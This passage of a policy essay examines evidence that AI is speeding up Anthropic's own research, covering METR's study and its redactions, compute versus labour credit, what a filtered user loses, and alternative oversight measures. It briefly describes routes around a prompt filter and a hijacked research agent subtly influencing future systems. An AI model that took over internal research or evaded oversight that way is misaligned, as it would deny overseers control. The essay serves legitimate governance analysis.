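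Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research. That share doesn't convert directly into speed, because the tasks that people still lead may be the ones that limit the overall pace. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead research at the company by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI currently speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

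METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Taken literally, if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. A filter on customers' prompts does not affect the 0.8 that AI contributed.

### Criticisms of the METR study

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic makes a similar case for the filter. The redactions may well protect more than the filter does, since a research method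 that saves a competitor months of experiments could help it more than assistance with its code.

Some of the apparent acceleration may also be a single jump. Thezvi concedes that the public models alone fit a jump in progress at Mythos with no other change in its rate. METR's data on internal models count against this simple explanation. But dprkay (2026) finds, in the pseudonymous forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress about 1.63 times as fast as before. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent change look larger. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates rose further towards the end of the study.

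The dispute that matters most for policy is about computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, objects that researchers also use compute to run models that write code, design experiments and generate data. Every leading developer has greatly expanded this use since METR's baseline period.

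Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt to show how much this could matter:

progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Here *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *C* is the compute for testing ideas. If AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, the rate of progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised it to only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times the old rate, so less than half the increase comes directly from AI labour. Tadepalli reaches the same conclusion about Anthropic, assuming the company expanded its research compute in proportion to the help it got from AI.

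The calculation depends on that assumption. A company might have bought the extra compute only because AI gave it more ideas to test, and then one could reasonably credit AI with part of the compute's effect too.

Whether Anthropic has crossed one of its own safety thresholds depends partly on how people divide the credit for progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold's two conditions: progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating research, not growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, thinks it already has. If Tadepalli is right, the first condition may be met while the second is still debatable.

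None of this shows that AI now develops its successors by itself. Hyperdimensional suggests that human researchers usually specify the "well-specified" tasks. But AI can speed up a company's research considerably while people remain in charge, and a filter on outside users doesn't affect that either.

### What does a blocked user lose?

A filter withholds only what a user can't get elsewhere. Let *M* be how well someone could do a prohibited task with the blocked model. Let *O*, *R* and *W* be how well they could do it with the fallback model, the best model from a rival company and the best open-weight model. Then the loss in ability is at most

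*M* − max(*O*, *R*, *W*),

and it is zero if any substitute is as good. Switching suppliers also costs some time. On the other hand, a user can keep the blocked model for every part of a project that the filter allows and use a substitute for the rest.

A user whose prompt is filtered still gets at least the fallback's help. A company that Anthropic blocks could avoid any loss by switching to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, if either sells a model that is as good at this work and doesn't filter it.

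Anthropic's own Sonnet 5.5, which may not have this filter, may be a close substitute for Opus 5.5. It scores 1.19 points lower on Anthropic's general capability index. According to dprkay, the recent trend in METR's graph is about 29 points a year. If the index and the graph use the same scale, Sonnet 5.5 is about two weeks of progress behind.

Even if every company adopts a filter, users can run open-weight models without one. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model, released in April 2026, was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek benefits if the gap looks small, and the estimate predates Fable 5. If the gap is still about that size, anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model, including any company training a frontier model, will be able to use one within half a year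 for work that requires a filtered model today.

The difference in ability may grow even if the gap stays at a few months. At 1.9 times the old pace, three to six months bring as much progress as roughly six to eleven months did before. If Anthropic keeps accelerating and the developers of open-weight models don't, the filter will withhold more. It would also withhold more if a future model were much better at research than at the general tasks in the index.

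Even a large difference in ability on the filtered tasks may delay a whole project only slightly. Let *q* be the share of a project's time that the filtered tasks would take with the blocked model, and suppose these tasks take *k* times as long with the substitute. The project then takes

(1 − *q*) + *qk*

times as long. If *q* is 20% and *k* is 1.5, a 12-month project takes 10% longer, or 13.2 months, a delay of about five weeks. If the substitute makes the tasks only 10% slower, the delay is about a week. Nobody has published measurements of *q* or *k* for developers that Anthropic blocks, so the true delay could be well outside this range.

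A survey gives a rough sense of how large *k* could be. METR's *Featured Research* reports on 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the real gain was so large. If their estimates were right, a typical respondent who lost AI altogether would lose 29% to 50% of the value of their work, and someone who moved to a slightly weaker model should lose much less. Frontier engineers may depend on AI more than these workers did in early 2026.

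The filter also doesn't affect competitors' access to Anthropic's unreleased models, because no customer can use them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, and METR's higher estimate of the acceleration depends on them.

### Measures that don't depend on reading a prompt

**Verified access** would require researchers to prove who they are and what they work on before they get the full model. A request about a slow kernel doesn't include that information. A safety group could then study pretraining without being blocked whenever its code resembled a frontier developer's. But an approved group could share its access, or publish code that a careless developer later uses. The company would also decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, so verification wouldn't satisfy people who object to Anthropic having that power.

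**Account-level monitoring** looks at how a customer uses the service over weeks, so it can detect a project whose individual requests all look ordinary. It can also use evidence such as spending, which rewording prompts doesn't hide. OpenAI's median researcher spends roughly $600 a day on agents, and at that rate a staff of 500 would spend $300,000 a day. A large bank's programmers might spend as much, so a reviewer would need evidence of the customer's purpose before cutting anyone off. Monitoring also misses any work done with another supplier's model or an open-weight one.

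**Limits on computing power** would apply whichever model a developer used, and they could cover the leading companies too. Tadepalli argues that his result favours restricting research compute in particular. In his example equation, if AI makes research labour four times as productive and the company also quadruples its research compute, progress becomes four times as fast. If compute stays constant, progress becomes only about 2.1 times as fast.

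Better training methods would gradually weaken such a limit on compute. In the investor video, Brown explains that a "compute multiplier" of 4 lets Anthropic use 25 units of compute to train a model that would otherwise need 100. With the same multiplier, a developer limited to 100 units could train a model that would otherwise need 400. Multipliers also combine, and Anthropic expects Claude to eventually discover them by itself. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady. It would also need a way to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers.

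**Oversight of internal use** covers activity that the filter leaves out entirely. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up of its research below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR read both versions and calculated from figures in the private one that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

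An inspector could also look for security problems that don't involve customers. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI agents doing research inside a laboratory have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who took control of such an agent could subtly influence the company's future systems.

METR's study depended on Anthropic, which invited the researchers, withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and decided what the public could read. McCandlish says the evaluators Anthropic has promised to embed are separate from the study, which he cites as a reason to have them. Hyperdimensional supports embedded evaluators and audits for the largest developers but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because developers also need AI to monitor their agents and to do safety research. Thezvi wants Congress to see the unredacted report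 and backs a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

Inspection alone doesn't slow AI self-improvement. METR could report that Anthropic's pace had probably doubled, but it had no power to make the company slow down. For oversight to slow a developer, it would need a rule about what happens when inspectors find that the developer has crossed a threshold, and someone other than the developer to enforce that rule.
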